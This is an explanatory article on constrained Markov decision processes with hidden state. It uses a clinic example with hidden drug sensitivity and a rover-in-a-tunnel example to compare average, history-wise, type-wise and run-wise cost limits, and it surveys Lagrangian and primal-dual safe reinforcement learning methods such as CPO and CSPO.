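# Limiting harm to each individual in constrained decision processes with hidden state

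## Decisions under a cost limit when the state is hidden

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices in which a decision-maker seeks as much reward as possible while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. It is the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error and must not do damage. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the areas where such methods matter.

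The cost limit in the standard model applies to an average, so a hospital could meet it across all its patients while a small group of them suffers many times the permitted harm. If the hospital could recognise the members of that group, it could treat them differently at little loss to anyone else. Often it can't, because the trait that makes a patient vulnerable shows only through imperfect tests or through the harm itself. The hospital could reasonably limit the average harm over everyone, the expected harm to each kind of patient, the expected harm given each patient's record so far, or the harm that each patient actually suffers. Even with the same patients and the same numerical limit, these choices lead to quite different treatment.

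### States, actions, rewards and costs

The Markov decision process (MDP), the model without constraints, came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function r. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the decision-maker takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for that action. Both depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history, which is the Markov property. The decision-maker sees the state at every step.

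A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state. More generally it assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, so that chance settles the choice. An action taken now affects which states come later, so the measure of a policy is the total reward it brings over time, with later rewards discounted:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

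E is the expectation over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. The discount factor γ is below 1, which keeps the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the sum as the expected undiscounted total if the process stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, such a process would run for 20 steps on average.

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a ceiling d. Putting c in place of r in the formula above gives V_c(π), the expected discounted cost of the policy, and the problem becomes:

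maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

If there are several costs, each has its own limit. Wachi and colleagues credit the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They say it is popular because cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and still use tools built for ordinary MDPs.

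In an ordinary MDP, there is a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Under a cost limit, the best policy can depend on the starting state and may have to randomise. Suppose the only profitable action costs 8 and the limit is 1. A policy that never randomises cannot use the action at all, but one that takes it with probability 1/8 meets the limit exactly.

In that small example, one run in eight costs 8 and the rest cost nothing, which shows why a limit on expected cost is a weak safety guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard CMDP limit and states that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". The paper also proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the learning process, every policy selected during training keeps its *expected* cost under the ceiling. The theorem gives no figure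 for the share of runs, or of people, whose own cost stays under it.

A toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates how far single runs can stray from the mean. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If the limit on expected damage is c, an optimal policy moves left each time with probability c/(1 + c). At c = 5 that probability is 5/6. The damage averages 5, but one run in six has no damage and about a third of runs have more than 5. A policy that moves left exactly five times and then right earns the same expected reward, with damage of 5 every time. The variation between runs adds no expected reward in this problem, but a limit on expected damage gives the decision-maker no reason to avoid it.

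### Hidden state and the belief

A doctor sees symptoms and test results rather than the disease. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models problems like this, where the decision-maker sees observations but not the state. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

Acting on the latest observation alone works badly. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in an office building whose corridors look alike: without memory, the robot would do the same thing at every spot with the same appearance. It needs to take its past into account, though it doesn't have to store the whole of it. The belief is enough. This is the probability distribution b over states given everything observed and done so far. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns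 the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum on the right applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives the probability of each state before the observation. Multiplying by O then shifts weight toward the states that make the observation more likely. The division only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues run the update on a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of those three. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west. The robot tries to move east and does not see the goal, so its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot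 is now fairly confident that it is in the last cell, but it can't become certain, because any of its moves may have failed.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the decision-maker has computed it correctly, further details of the past add no information about the present state. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs even when the world has only two states, which makes exact solutions hard to compute. The model also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and most actions do some of each. For example, a trial dose treats the patient and also shows how the patient reacts.

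A constrained POMDP adds a cost limit to a POMDP. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) write the problem as in a CMDP, maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d, except that π now maps the full history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) write both values as functions of the belief. The limit is then V_c(b₀) ≤ d, where b₀ is the *initial* belief, so it applies only once, before anyone has observed anything. The expectation also averages over more than it did in a CMDP with a single known starting state, because it includes the hidden state and all the records that might build up. A patient with a worrying record can therefore exceed the limit as long as enough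 patients with reassuring records stay below it.

### Hidden traits that do not change

For harm to individuals, the hidden state that matters most is often a person's type, θ, a fixed trait such as sensitivity to a drug. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) models this case with transition probabilities that depend on a hidden parameter, which keeps its value for the whole task. The model is a simpler kind of POMDP. It becomes an ordinary MDP once θ is known, and because θ never changes, the belief about it changes only when evidence arrives. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) studies a related model, the latent MDP, in which one of M possible MDPs is chosen at random at the start of every episode and the decision-maker is never told which. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adds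 a cost function and a cost limit to the hidden-parameter model. Its policy uses a representation of the parameter derived from the transitions seen so far.

All of these assume that types have known or learnable frequencies, but a problem can also be posed without them. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) distinguishes a hidden mixture, where chance draws the environment from a given distribution before the decision-maker starts, from a multi-environment POMDP, where an adversary chooses the environment and the policy has to cope with each one. A similar distinction applies to cost limits. An average limit weights each type by how common it is, so a rare type has little influence on it, whereas a limit that has to hold for each type separately does not depend on how common the type is.

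### One clinic, four limits

For example, a doctor treats 1,000 patients with the same illness. One hundred are sensitive to a strong drug and 900 tolerate it, but nobody can observe which type a patient is. The strong treatment gives a reward of 10, and its side effects have a cost of 8 for a sensitive patient and 0 for a tolerant one. The standard treatment gives a reward of 6 and has no side effects. The ceiling d on cost is 1. Before choosing, the doctor runs a test that identifies either type correctly with probability 0.8. The doctor makes only one treatment decision per patient, so discounting has no effect.

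Before the test, the belief that a given patient is sensitive is 0.1. A patient's type does not change, so the update needs no transition step:

- after a positive test: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31
- after a negative test: (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.027

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of the 260 patients who test positive, 80 are sensitive to the drug, compared with 20 of the 740 who test negative. A patient who tests positive is therefore still more likely than not to tolerate the drug. The expected cost of the strong treatment is 0.8 before the test, about 2.46 after a positive result and about 0.22 after a negative one.

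Another useful measure, besides reward and cost, is the harm rate, the share of individuals who end up worse off than they would have been under a stated default action. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) writes it as P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)), where X is what the decision-maker can see about a person, Y(0) is that person's outcome under the default, and Y(π(X)) is the outcome under the policy's action. Other authors call the same quantity the fraction negatively affected. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define it for each visible state and each pair of actions, and note that it can be large even when the policy's action has the better average outcome. In the clinic, the default is the standard treatment. If reward and cost are counted in the same units, a sensitive patient on the strong drug ends up with 10 − 8 = 2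 instead of 6, while a tolerant patient gets 10 instead of 6. The harm rate is therefore the share of all patients who are sensitive and receive the strong drug.

An **average limit** bounds the expected cost over all patients, test results and chance events. Giving everyone the strong treatment has an expected cost of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is under the ceiling of 1, and it earns the highest possible reward, 10. So the doctor gives it to everyone and doesn't use the test. Every sensitive patient bears a cost of 8, eight times the ceiling, and the harm rate is 10%. The limit would rule this out only if more than 12.5% of patients were sensitive.

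**History-wise limit.** Here the bound on expected cost must hold again after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur. Ho and colleagues write it as

W(h_t) + γ^t V_c(b_t) ≤ d for every history h_t that can occur

where W(h_t) is the expected cost of the actions already taken, each one valued at the belief held when the decision-maker took it, and V_c(b_t) is the expected cost still to come. After a positive test the strong treatment has an expected cost of 2.46, so it is out. After a negative test the figure is 0.22, and the treatment is allowed. The 740 patients with negative tests get the strong drug and the other 260 get the standard one. The mean reward is 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 6 = 8.96, the mean cost is 0.16, and the harm rate is 2%, namely the 20 sensitive patients whom the test missed.

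The formula doesn't let the doctor choose the drug at random for patients who test positive. If the strong drug were chosen with probability 0.4, their expected cost before the draw would be just under 1. But once the strong drug is chosen, its full expected cost of 2.46 enters W, and the next check fails.

Another odd property of the history-wise limit is that extra information can reduce the achievable reward. If the clinic had no test, the belief would stay at 0.1, the expected cost of the strong drug would stay at 0.8, and everyone could have it. Introducing the test lowers the reward from 10 to 8.96 and the harm rate from 10% to 2%. Extra information can never reduce the achievable reward under an average limit, because the doctor is free to ignore it. The history-wise limit applies to the belief, so the doctor can't ignore a test result that changes it.

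The **type-wise limit** requires the expected cost to stay within the ceiling separately for individuals of each type. For a sensitive patient, the expected cost is 8 times the probability of getting the strong drug, so at most one sensitive patient in eight may get it. The doctor should therefore give the strong drug only after negative tests, where there are 36 tolerant patients for each sensitive one (720 to 20), compared with 2.25 after positive tests (180 to 80). A sensitive patient tests negative with probability 0.2, so the doctor can give the strong drug after a negative test with probability 0.125 ÷ 0.2 = 0.625. The mean reward is 6 + 4 × 0.74 × 0.625 = 7.85, the mean cost is 0.1, and the harm rate is 1.25%.

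This solution needs a lottery, so two patients with the same negative result can get different drugs. Ho and colleagues observe that constrained POMDPs may require randomisation in general. Here, a fixed rule for negative tests would either exceed the ceiling, with an expected cost of 1.6 for a sensitive patient, or leave most of it unused. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost. One sensitive patient in eight suffers the full cost of 8, and the other seven suffer none.

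**Run-wise limit.** This limit bounds the cost actually incurred on every possible run. After a negative test, there is still a 2.7% chance that the patient is sensitive, and a sensitive patient on the strong drug incurs a cost of 8, so nobody can be given the drug. The reward falls to 6, and there is no harm. A better test would not help if it still sometimes missed a sensitive patient, because any chance of a cost of 8 rules the drug out.

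| Limit | Condition | Who gets the strong drug | Mean reward | Expected cost to a sensitive patient | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | V_c(π) ≤ d | everyone | 10 | 8 | 10% |
| History-wise | W(h_t) + γ^t V_c(b_t) ≤ d for every history h_t that can occur | all with a negative test | 8.96 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Type-wise | V_c(π, θ) ≤ d for every type θ | 62.5% of those with a negative test, by lot | 7.85 | 1 | 1.25% |
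| Run-wise | c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + … ≤ d with probability 1 | nobody | 6 | 0 | 0% |

In the table, V_c(π, θ) is the expected cost of the policy to a person of type θ.

### Which limit implies which

If no run costs more than d, the average cost can't exceed d either, whether it is taken over everyone or over a single type, so the run-wise limit implies both the average limit and the type-wise limit. The type-wise limit implies the average limit because the population's mean cost is a weighted mean of the mean costs for each type. The history-wise limit also implies the average limit, because at the start, when the history is empty, it reduces to V_c(b₀) ≤ d. None of these implications holds in reverse.

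Type-wise and history-wise limits do not imply each other. Treating everyone who tests negative meets the history-wise limit but not the type-wise one, since the expected cost to a sensitive patient is 1.6. A perverse policy that gives the strong drug only to patients who test positive, and to a random 15% of them, does the opposite. The expected cost to a sensitive patient is 8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.96, which meets the type-wise limit. But whenever a patient is selected for the strong drug, the expected cost given that patient's record is 2.46, which violates the history-wise limit.

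The run-wise limit implies the history-wise limit in the clinic and wherever else there is a single costly decision. Over several steps the implication can fail, because W values each past action at the belief held when it was taken. Suppose that types A and B are equally common, d = 1, and there is no discounting. The policy first takes an action that costs type A one unit. An observation then reveals the type, and only people of type B get a second action, which costs them one unit. No run costs more than 1. But the account for a person of type B includes 0.5 for the first step, although that step cost this person nothing, and 1 for the second, so the total of 1.5 is over the ceiling. Revaluing past actions at the current belief would restore the implication, but every side effect that came to light would then count as a breach after the fact, and in the clinic the history-wise limit would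 become the run-wise one.

Wachi and colleagues sort seven common formulations into those that bound an expectation and those that must hold with probability 1, and they note that the stricter ones usually bring less reward. How much less depends heavily on whether the state is visible. If the doctor could see each patient's type, the run-wise limit would allow the strong drug for all 900 tolerant patients and yield a reward of 9.6 rather than 6. The history-wise limit would also yield 9.6, against 8.96 with hidden types, and the type-wise limit would yield 9.65, against 7.85. The average limit yields 10 either way, but only because the best policy under it in this clinic does not depend on type. Most of the reward lost by protecting individuals in this clinic is therefore lost because the doctor cannot see their types.

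Even when the planner knows the context, it matters whether a limit applies on average or in each context. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. Contexts A and B are equally likely, and a plan may break a safety limit at most 5% of the time. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and never breaks a limit in A, but does so 10% of the time in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If the 5% applies to the average, the planner can use the cautious plan in both contexts, and every violation falls in B. If it applies in each context, the planner must defer in B, and the mean reward drops from 0.80 to 0.55. When they trained policies in a wargame simulator, they likewise found that a method that constrained the average could meet its budget overall and still break limits at almost four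 times the allowed rate in a single scenario.

Researchers disagree about which quantity a safety limit should apply to. Some limit the average cost over everyone, as the standard CMDP does. Others require the limit to hold again after every history, or on every run. A third group uses a shield, which checks actions at run time and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. A fourth limits the harm rate, so that few people end up worse off than they would have been under a default.

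## First view: limit the average cost over everyone

When patients arrive at the clinic, nobody knows who is sensitive, so all 1,000 of them face the same risk, with an expected cost of 0.8 each. The moral argument for a single limit on the average cost is that it also limits the risk to each person at that point. An average limit also makes sense when the cost is a shared resource, such as money or hospital beds, because it doesn't much matter who uses it up.

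The best policy is also easier to compute under a limit on average cost than under the alternatives. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that linear programming finds, in polynomial time, the best randomised policy under limits on expected cost. If the limit has to hold on every run, or with a stated probability, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it exactly unless P = NP.

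### The linear programme

Expected reward is an awkward function of the policy, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply along each run. It becomes linear if one describes a policy by its occupancy measure q(s, a), the share of discounted time that the process spends in state s while the decision-maker takes action a:

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits the idea to work by Borkar in 1988. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) follows Altman's 1999 book in turning the discounted problem into a linear programme over q. If μ is the distribution of starting states, the programme is:

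maximise Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) r(s, a) ÷ (1 − γ), subject to

- Σ_a q(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) q(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) c(s, a) ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ d
- q(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first condition is a conservation law, under which the time spent in s′ comes from runs that either start or arrive there. The second is the cost limit. A solver returns q, and the resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) ÷ Σ_a′ q(s, a′).

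The programme also shows why the best policy may have to randomise. Without the cost limit, the permitted values of q form a polytope whose corners are policies that never randomise, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. The cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges. A policy at one of these new corners is a mixture of the two policies at the ends of the edge. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves a general version for continuous time: with N limits, some optimal policy is a mixture of N + 1 stationary policies, which depend only on the current state.

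The occupancy measure does not show how cost is spread over people. Suppose a treatment has two rounds, and a strong dose costs 1 in each. One clinic tosses a coin once for each patient and gives the strong dose in both rounds or in neither. Another tosses a coin for each patient in every round. If the state records only the round, the two clinics have the same q and the same mean cost of 1. But half the patients at the first clinic bear a cost of 2, compared with a quarter at the second. The programme values the two clinics equally, whatever reward and cost functions it uses.

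### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a charge on cost:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP problem with reward r − λc. The maximum, D(λ), is never lower than the best reward under the limit, because any policy that meets the limit has V_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so the penalty does not reduce its value. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises D(λ). If that minimum equals the best reward under the limit, strong duality holds, meaning there is no duality gap.

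Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy stays below the limit by a margin, V_c(π) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0. For finite problems, the result was already known from linear programming duality. Altman had also proved it for more general problems, under suitable conditions, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

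The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against the limit. For any two limits d₁ and d₂, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the best policies for each limit, because occupancy measures form a convex set. Its cost is at most halfway between d₁ and d₂, and its reward is exactly halfway between the two best rewards. The curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so it is concave. A concave curve has a supporting line at d, which touches the curve there and lies nowhere below it. The slope of this line is the optimal multiplier λ*, which is the extra reward per unit of a small increase in the limit.

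In the clinic with d = 1, λ* is zero because giving everyone the strong drug costs only 0.8. If the ceiling drops to 0.4, giving the drug to every patient with a negative test uses 0.16, and giving it to every patient with a positive test would use another 0.64. The doctor can therefore treat all the negatives and a randomly chosen 37.5% of the positives with the strong drug, for a mean reward of 9.35. For a patient who tests positive, the drug adds 4 units of reward at an expected cost of 2.46, so λ* = 4 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 1.625.

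At this multiplier, the penalty for treating a positive patient exactly cancels the gain. Treating all positive patients and treating none both maximise the Lagrangian, with mean costs of 0.8 and 0.16, but neither policy is right. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes constrained learning as ordinary learning plus "the relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables", but in the clinic the doctor must still work out the lottery after finding the multiplier.

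Slater's condition also keeps the multiplier λ* finite. If a strictly safe policy has a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the reward lost by switching to that policy, divided by ξ. In the clinic, the standard treatment has a margin of 0.4 and loses 3.35 in reward, so λ* can't exceed about 8.4. Zaccaria and colleagues use a similar bound when they learn from a finite window of recent observations. Strong duality can fail, however, when the limit must hold for every transition model in a set, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example.

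### Learning the price

When the transition probabilities are unknown, one can't write down the linear programme, but one can search for the multiplier by trial and error. The primal-dual method of Paternain and colleagues goes as follows, if one writes it for costs:

1. Set λ = 0.
2. Train a policy on the reward r − λc with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Run the policy and measure its mean cost V_c.
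4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η (V_c − d)), where η is a step size.
5. Return to step 2.

The penalty weight on cost rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, uses the same idea.

In the clinic with a ceiling of 0.4 and η = 1, λ starts at 0. Everyone gets the strong drug, the mean cost is 0.8, and λ rises by 0.4. This repeats until λ reaches 2.0, so the mean cost is twice the ceiling in each of the first five rounds. In the sixth round, λ is above 1.625, so patients who test positive get the standard treatment. The mean cost drops to 0.16, and λ falls by 0.24. From then on, the loop repeats every eight rounds, three with a cost of 0.8 and five with a cost of 0.16. The average over these eight rounds is exactly 0.4, though no single round has that cost. A smaller η would shrink the swings in λ, but the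 doctor would still switch between the same two policies.

Paternain and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved step 2 exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. They also show that using a neural network policy loses little. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the loss is proportional to ε ÷ (1 − γ). But they acknowledge that most networks in use aren't this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

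### From CPO to CSPO

The early deep-learning methods tried to avoid the swings in cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), dropped the slowly learned multiplier. At every update, CPO looks for the most rewarding policy within a small distance δ of the current one, subject to an estimate of the new policy's cost, and it computes the multiplier afresh from that local problem. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

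V_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest change in expected future cost that one action from the new policy brings about in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the allowance above the limit is 1,400 times ε_c, so the guarantee is weak unless ε_c is tiny.

The experiments were more encouraging. On simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a primal-dual baseline overshot and undershot it. In one task, the baseline kept a four-legged robot's cost roughly at the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350. The cost then spiked because the multiplier had not yet risen enough. Fixed penalties did worse on the same robot, which incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. This is good evidence for setting a limit and letting the algorithm find the penalty weight.

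PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019, returned to the learned multiplier because it takes little compute. Each round makes a few policy updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy, and then adjusts λ as in step 4. Unlike the full primal-dual loop, it doesn't train the policy to convergence before changing λ. Researchers also still build on CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

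*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the delay in the multiplier. While the policy is over the limit, the method adds a term to λ that is proportional to the size of the violation and inversely proportional to the squared gradient of the cost. The correction is therefore stronger where cost responds less to changes in the policy. The paper compares CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished below the limit on all nine, while PPO-Lagrangian finished above it on four, by up to 5.5. However, on a running task called HalfCheetah, several methods that also met the limit had higher rewards than CSPO.

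### Violations during learning

CSPO had good final scores, but it violated the limit while it learned. On the three tasks for which Belouadah and colleagues break down its recovery times, it took between 2 and 8 training epochs on average to get back under the limit after a violation. These violations harm no one in a simulator, but in a clinic every epoch would consist of patients, and the ones treated during the first five rounds of the loop above would not benefit from a policy that later met the limit.

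Averaging over the rounds hides this. A researcher could truthfully report that the clinic's loop had a mean cost of 0.4 over each cycle, even though three rounds in eight were at twice the limit. In the average, the low-cost rounds would offset the harm to patients in the high-cost rounds.

Episode-wise safety rules out such offsets between rounds. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, define it for a learner that uses policies π₁, …, π_K in K successive episodes. In terms of cost, it requires V_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k. Their algorithm meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small chance of failure. They prove this for linear CMDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. This structure lets the algorithm run with an amount of computation that doesn't depend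 on the number of states.

The algorithm requires a policy known in advance to meet the limit with a margin ξ. In each episode, it estimates rewards optimistically, to encourage exploration, and safety pessimistically. It then searches for the smallest weight on safety at which even the pessimistic estimate meets the limit. If no weight within a set range works, it uses the known safe policy. The number of episodes that require this fallback because the estimates are too uncertain grows only with the logarithm of K, but it also grows with 1/ξ², so halving the margin could quadruple that number. The total reward lost to learning grows roughly as √K/ξ.

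If one episode is one patient, "zero violation in every episode" means that the expected cost of the policy the doctor uses for that patient stays within the ceiling, though the patient's actual cost may exceed it. With the original ceiling of 1, a doctor could meet this condition by giving everyone the strong drug from the first day. Kitamura and colleagues contrast their condition with instantaneous constraints, which apply at every step. They consider these too strict for some tasks. For example, a drone can use a lot of energy for a while as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

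### One person's low cost pays for another's high cost

Because an average limit weights each type by how common it is, a type that makes up a share p of the population can bear an expected cost of up to d/p if everyone else bears none. With d = 1, that is 10 for a type that makes up a tenth of the patients and 100 for one that makes up a hundredth. The multiplier doesn't prevent this, because it weights every unit of cost equally, whoever bears it. The argument from ignorance also weakens once the test results arrive. A patient who has tested positive no longer faces the same risk as everyone else, and the average limit permits an expected cost of 2.46 for that patient.

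Defenders of the classical model have a good reply, which is that nothing in it requires a single limit. If some groups need protection, add a limit for each. When group membership is visible, it can be part of the state, and the limit for group g, whose share of the population is P(g), is one more linear condition:

Σ_{s in g, a} q(s, a) c(s, a) ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ P(g) d

The same method works for different starting states. The problem is still a linear programme, and the strong duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues allows any finite number of limits. Each group has its own multiplier, so the penalty for harm can differ between groups.

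Hidden types take one more step. The policy can't depend on the type, so the programme has to run over records of observations and actions instead of states. Let P(θ) be the share of people who are of type θ, b_h(θ) the belief, after record h, that a given person is one of them, and c(θ, a) the cost of action a to that type. Define a new cost

c_θ(h, a) = b_h(θ) c(θ, a) ÷ P(θ)

The reweighted cost, averaged over all patients, is exactly V_c(π, θ), the expected cost to a person of type θ. A type-wise limit is therefore a limit on the average of this reweighted cost. This approach is hard to scale because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of steps.

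In the clinic there are only two records, a positive and a negative test. Let x₊ and x₋ be the probabilities of giving the strong drug after each. With d = 1, the programme is:

maximise 6 + 1.04 x₊ + 2.96 x₋, subject to 6.4 x₊ + 1.6 x₋ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₊, x₋ ≤ 1

The solution is x₊ = 0 and x₋ = 0.625, the same as the type-wise policy found earlier, so the reply works here. The multiplier also shows how much mean reward is lost by tightening the sensitive patients' limit. It is 1.85, so raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would add 0.185 to the mean reward.

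It works because the model lists "sensitive" as a type. Suppose the clinic sets limits only for the groups it can see, patients who test positive and patients who test negative. Every patient who tests negative then gets the strong drug, as do 41% of those who test positive, chosen at random. Both groups meet the limit and the mean reward is 9.38, but the expected cost to a sensitive patient is 4.2.

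Even a named type can contain a subtype that bears a much higher cost. If 90 of the 100 sensitive patients would bear a cost of 5 from the strong drug and the other 10 a cost of 35, the average for the type would still be 8, and the programme would produce the same policy. Those 10 patients would then face an expected cost of about 4.4. A further limit for the subtype would fix this, but adding it requires knowing that the subtype exists.

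Extra limits can also leave no permitted policy at all. For example, suppose every patient must get one of two drugs, and neither is harmless for everyone. Drug A has a cost of 8 for the 10% of patients of one type, and drug B has a cost of 8 for the other 90%. Giving everyone drug A has an average cost of 0.8, which meets an average limit of 1. But if the types are hidden and there is no test, any lottery between the drugs gives at least one type an expected cost of 4 or more, so no policy can meet a limit below 4 for each type.

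Adding limits also makes the problem harder to solve. The theorem of Kitamura and colleagues covers only a single constraint and a fixed starting state. According to McMahan, if the clinic doesn't use lotteries, even finding a policy that meets two or more limits is NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm finds approximate solutions in polynomial time, but they may exceed each limit slightly, and the number of limits has to stay fixed as the problem grows.

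The reply also requires far more data than the single limit does. Under the type-wise policy, one sensitive patient in eight bears a cost of 8. To estimate the mean cost to sensitive patients with a standard error of 0.1, the clinic would need about 700 of them, which means about 7,000 patients overall. It would need only about 80 patients to estimate the mean cost over everyone with the same standard error. If only 1% of patients were sensitive, it would need about 70,000 patients instead of 7,000. The clinic would also have to find out which of the patients who never received the strong drug were sensitive to it.

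## Second view: limit the cost after every history or on every run

A separate limit for each type protects only the types someone has listed. Another approach is to keep a single limit but recheck it whenever new evidence arrives, so that reassuring histories can't offset a worrying one. Ho and colleagues develop this idea for hidden states and call the result a recursively constrained POMDP. Stricter versions limit the actual cost of each run.

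### A rover and a rocky tunnel

Ho and colleagues start with the example of a rover that has to get through a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor distinguishes rocky ground from smooth ground with an accuracy of 0.8, and the expected cost must not exceed 5.

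Suppose the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A. The belief that the tunnel is rocky rises to 0.8, so the expected cost of entering is 8. The rover could take tunnel B at no cost, but the optimal policy under the average limit sends it into tunnel A. The limit applies only to the expected cost before the sensor reports anything. Half the time the sensor reports rocks, and entering costs 8 on average. The other half it reports smooth ground, and entering costs 2 on average. The mean is 5, exactly the limit.

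In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can go round the tunnels at the start, which earns 10 and always costs 5. Or it can drive up to them, take a reading and enter tunnel A, which earns 12. Entering regardless of the reading also has an expected cost of 5, so this policy meets the average limit and is optimal. Out of 100 rovers, 50 would get a warning and enter anyway, and 40 of those would hit rocks, as would 10 of the 50 with reassuring readings. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning lotteries would not prevent it, because this policy doesn't use one.

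In this example, going round the tunnels gives every rover a cost of 5 instead of giving half of them a cost of 10. This does not reduce the average damage, and it lowers the reward by 2 units, so a planner who cares only about total damage has no reason to go round.

### Why replanning changes the answer

When the rover gets its warning, it has incurred no cost yet. A planner that starts afresh at that point with the same limit of 5 will rule out tunnel A, although the original plan was to enter it.

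This can't happen in an ordinary MDP or POMDP, where the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal for the problem that remains, whatever has happened so far. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming relies on it to solve the last decision first and work backwards. The principle fails under an average limit. Entering after a warning is compatible with the limit only because the cost of entering after a reassuring reading is so low, so nobody can settle what to do in one case without knowing the policy for the other. One could give the planner the cost of every other branch, but that requires already knowing the optimal policy.

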